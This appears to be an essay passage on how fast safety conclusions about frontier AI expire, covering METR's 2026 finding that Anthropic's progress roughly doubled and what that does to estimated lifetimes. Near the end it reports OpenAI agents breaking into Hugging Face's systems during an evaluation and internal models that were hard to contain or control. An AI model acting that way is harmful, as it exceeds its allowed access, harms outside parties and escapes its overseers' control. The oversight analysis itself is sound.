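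Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommended that a safety case specify the model version, the uses and the capability levels for which it holds. They also recommended that it list events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in test results, a wider range of uses or new information about threats. They wanted developers to collect reports of odd behaviour and near misses and use them to revise their estimate of the risk. Several of these recommendations resemble the conditions in the EU code, but the reviewers wanted measurable limits.

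They judged the case by the standards for deploying a model, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or meant it as research. If it was research, some of the criticism is too harsh. The request for an end date seems fair either way, since DeepMind had claimed that the case would hold for a while.

The review took six people about one day a week for three months. Even if they had started on the day DeepMind published the safety case, they would have finished with only one month of its four-month period left. Their paper came out in April 2026, about seven months after that period ended.

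## July to December 2026: faster development and shorter lifetimes

If AI models help build their successors, stronger models arrive earlier, so a conclusion about today's models expires sooner. In the lifetime formula, this shortens the doubling time. It affects published conclusions as well as new ones, even if the tested model hasn't changed. In November 2026, METR published evidence from inside Anthropic that AI models had sped up development there.

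### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR researchers worked inside Anthropic for a combined total of roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they saw scores for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

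METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had also shown the Mythos Preview jump. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

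Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the public models alone would fit a single step up at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That explanation no longer works once unreleased internal models are included. So in November, people who had only the public scores could still reasonably have believed that there had been no lasting change in the pace of development.

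METR guessed that AI help accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. It was more confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the speed-up began. This fits Anthropic's statement that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research. The cause affects how long the faster pace will last, because progress returns to its old rate after a one-off improvement, whereas help from AI should increase as the models get better. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

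Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. That is a better arrangement than the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when OpenAI had to approve the report. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. The 80% figure in particular relies on METR's judgment. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

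### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI automating research is a plausible cause. This threshold is much lower than METR's 2025 threshold for automated AI research and serves as an early warning.

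Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models the company had on 15 July. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less definite in a private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

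METR calculated from one of the indicators in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. It thought the public report understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism seems fair, because a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine 1.3 or 1.5 and expect the threshold to be some way off.

Anthropic's position then changed quickly:

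| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on a doubling of progress |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | not yet reached |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | no sustained doubling because of AI |
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended share filing | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | progress about twice as fast, mostly because of AI |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | this model doesn't meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
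| 10 November | Anthropic's second amended filing | threshold met |

Zinner (2026) reconciled the last two entries, which look contradictory, by explaining in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

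Judging by expected progress gives people time to act, because a company that waits until it has measured a doubling will already have been moving at the faster pace for months. But outsiders are even less able to check an expectation than a measurement, and Anthropic's redactions included its forecasts.

Anthropic met the threshold 118 days after the date covered by its August report. METR thought the July models might already have crossed it. If so, the public statement was wrong from the start. METR still agreed with the broader conclusion that catastrophic risk from those models had been low.

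### Google DeepMind's contrary report

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

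Both companies could be right about themselves. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4, roughly as one would expect if Anthropic had accelerated and some of its rivals hadn't. METR also suggested other explanations, that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks less than others did. If the index did underrate the earlier models, part of Anthropic's apparent speed-up comes from a starting point that was too low.

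In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This could mean that DeepMind had sped up since October. But AI could also do a large share of the work while progress stays steady, because new ideas get harder to find and a lab needs more and more research effort to keep its pace. In that case, AI's help would not shorten the lifetime of a conclusion, which depends only on how fast capability grows.

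### What twice the pace does to a lifetime

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, was 2.9 doublings below 20 hours. With a four-month doubling time, those doublings take 11.6 months, and subtracting the two-month head start gives a lifetime of 9.6 months. If progress is twice as fast, the doublings take 5.8 months but the head start is still two months, so the lifetime is 3.8 months.

The lifetime therefore falls by 60% and not by half. If a company's unreleased models are two months ahead of its public ones, they used to be half a doubling ahead, and at the faster pace they are a whole doubling ahead. METR's range of speed-ups gives very different results:

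| Speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Doubling time | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no acceleration | 4 months | 9.6 months |
| 1.3 | low figure that wouldn't surprise METR | 3.1 months | 6.9 months |
| 1.4 | METR's analysis with all developers' models | 2.9 months | 6.3 months |
| 2 | METR's main estimate | 2 months | 3.8 months |
| 3 | high figure that wouldn't surprise METR | 1.3 months | 1.9 months |

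METR's investigation took 85 days from its first day at Anthropic to publication. That would use up most of a lifetime of 3.8 months.

A conclusion's lifetime can also shorten after publication. If the pace of development doubles three months into a lifetime of 9.6 months, the remaining 6.6 months shrink to 3.3. Readers of the original report wouldn't know unless the developer or an evaluator told them.

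The table assumes one speed-up followed by steady growth. Cotra worries that the gains will compound, with better models speeding up research further and so producing still better models sooner. Suppose each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, starting from four months. Then $n$ doublings take

$$4 \times \frac{1-0.8^{\,n}}{1-0.8} = 20\,(1-0.8^{\,n}) \text{ months}$$

After subtracting the head start, the lifetime is 7.5 months with a danger level of 20 hours and 12.7 months with a danger level of 167 hours. Under steady growth, the higher danger level would have added about a year, but here it adds only five months. Mathematically, any number of doublings fits into 20 months, though something would interrupt such growth in reality. Still, a wide margin gives much less protection when progress speeds up further progress.

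The 20% rate is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but according to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR is right, Greenblatt's forecast was much too low, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction.

### Why the old danger level no longer works

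These lifetimes are only illustrative, because they combine a speed-up at Anthropic with the time horizon of an OpenAI model from a year earlier, and assume that doubling the growth of Anthropic's index halves the doubling time of horizons. More importantly, the best models have passed the horizons in the example. For a model with a 20-hour horizon, the formula gives a lifetime of minus two months, so the conclusion would have expired before anyone published it.

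METR evidently doesn't believe that, since it still judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low. It treated 20 hours as a safe level, not the start of the danger. A new calculation would need a higher danger level and a way to measure how far current models are below it. In June, METR's tasks couldn't provide an upper limit for Mythos 5. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

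One alternative is to measure how much AI speeds up researchers. METR's 2025 threshold already used this measure and was set at more than ten times. Cotra estimated that Anthropic's researchers might now be about ten times as fast, which would put them roughly at the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment and saw only the public version.

The estimate starts from the fact that progress comes from both more computation and better algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally, so that doubling the rate of discovery through work alone takes four times as much work. If overall progress is $s$ times as fast, and $c$ and $a$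 are the old growth rates (in logarithms) from computation and algorithms, the speed-up that researchers need is

$$\left(s + (s-1)\,\frac{c}{a}\right)^2$$

In Anthropic's 2024 estimates, computation grows 4.2-fold a year, and algorithms and post-training together contribute a further factor of 8.4. With these estimates, $s = 2$ requires algorithms to improve 2.7 times as fast and researchers to work about seven times as fast, which is in the middle of Cotra's initial range of four to nine. Cotra later raised the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easiest discoveries sooner.

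Squaring greatly widens the uncertainty. With $s$ at 1.3, the formula gives a researcher speed-up of about 2, and with $s$ at 3 it gives about 19. That range is too wide to tell whether Anthropic has reached a threshold of ten. In a note published by METR (2026) in July, a METR researcher made a lower guess, that overall progress would double when researchers were about 3.5 times as fast.

Cotra reported that Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up from internal models at about 12 times, compared with about four times for Mythos Preview in the spring. That agrees with Cotra's calculation, but this kind of direct evidence may be unreliable, because people have judged their own speed poorly before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that an outside party survey Anthropic's employees and managers, and that the company explain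 how much it trusts its own survey. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, estimates a speed-up of only 1.6 times for engineering work at Anthropic and OpenAI, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

The amount of code written is also an inconclusive measure. The July note lists several reasons why a large rise in output might overstate the benefit of AI. AI-written code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same thing. AI may also speed people up more than 20-fold on minor code that they would never have written before and that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as their normal work. At 20 times the speed and 5% of the value, an hour spent on such code is worth no more than an hour of normal work was before.

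Controlled trials can err in the other direction, and METR's newer study of developers probably did. In February, METR (2026) noted that this study paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the original study, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI.

METR argued in 2025 that a tenfold speed-up would require nearly full automation of engineering, with very little oversight. A year later it found that AI couldn't yet handle the most important parts of training without people. So either Cotra's estimate is too high or researchers can become ten times as fast while still directing the crucial work. The first seems more likely, because the calculation magnifies errors. But if the estimate is right, a tenfold speed-up can happen without the danger METR had in mind, and evaluators would have to look directly at how much AI does without supervision.

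### Models that stay inside

A model can do harm before anyone has reached a conclusion about its risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR later investigated the incident. Because the harm happened during testing, even the earliest possible test would not have prevented it unless the test environment was secure.

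On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

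Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it and limits how many people can give it tasks. It helps much less with dangers that arise inside the company, because the model can still speed up research and someone can still steal its weights. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

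If a company stops releasing its best models but keeps improving them, its internal head start also grows, and tests of its public models become less and less useful for judging the risk. In the example with a doubling time of two months, the danger is 5.8 months of growth away. If the company's unreleased models are six months ahead, a conclusion based on its public models has expired before it is published.

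An outsider would then have to examine the company's internal models and how it uses them. METR has proposed that developers let it study three things: their internal incidents, including whether training might hide signs of worse misalignment; whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught; and how much AI is speeding up progress inside the company. Developers would have to agree to this access and to dates for the reviews, since a model that is never released has no release date to prompt one.
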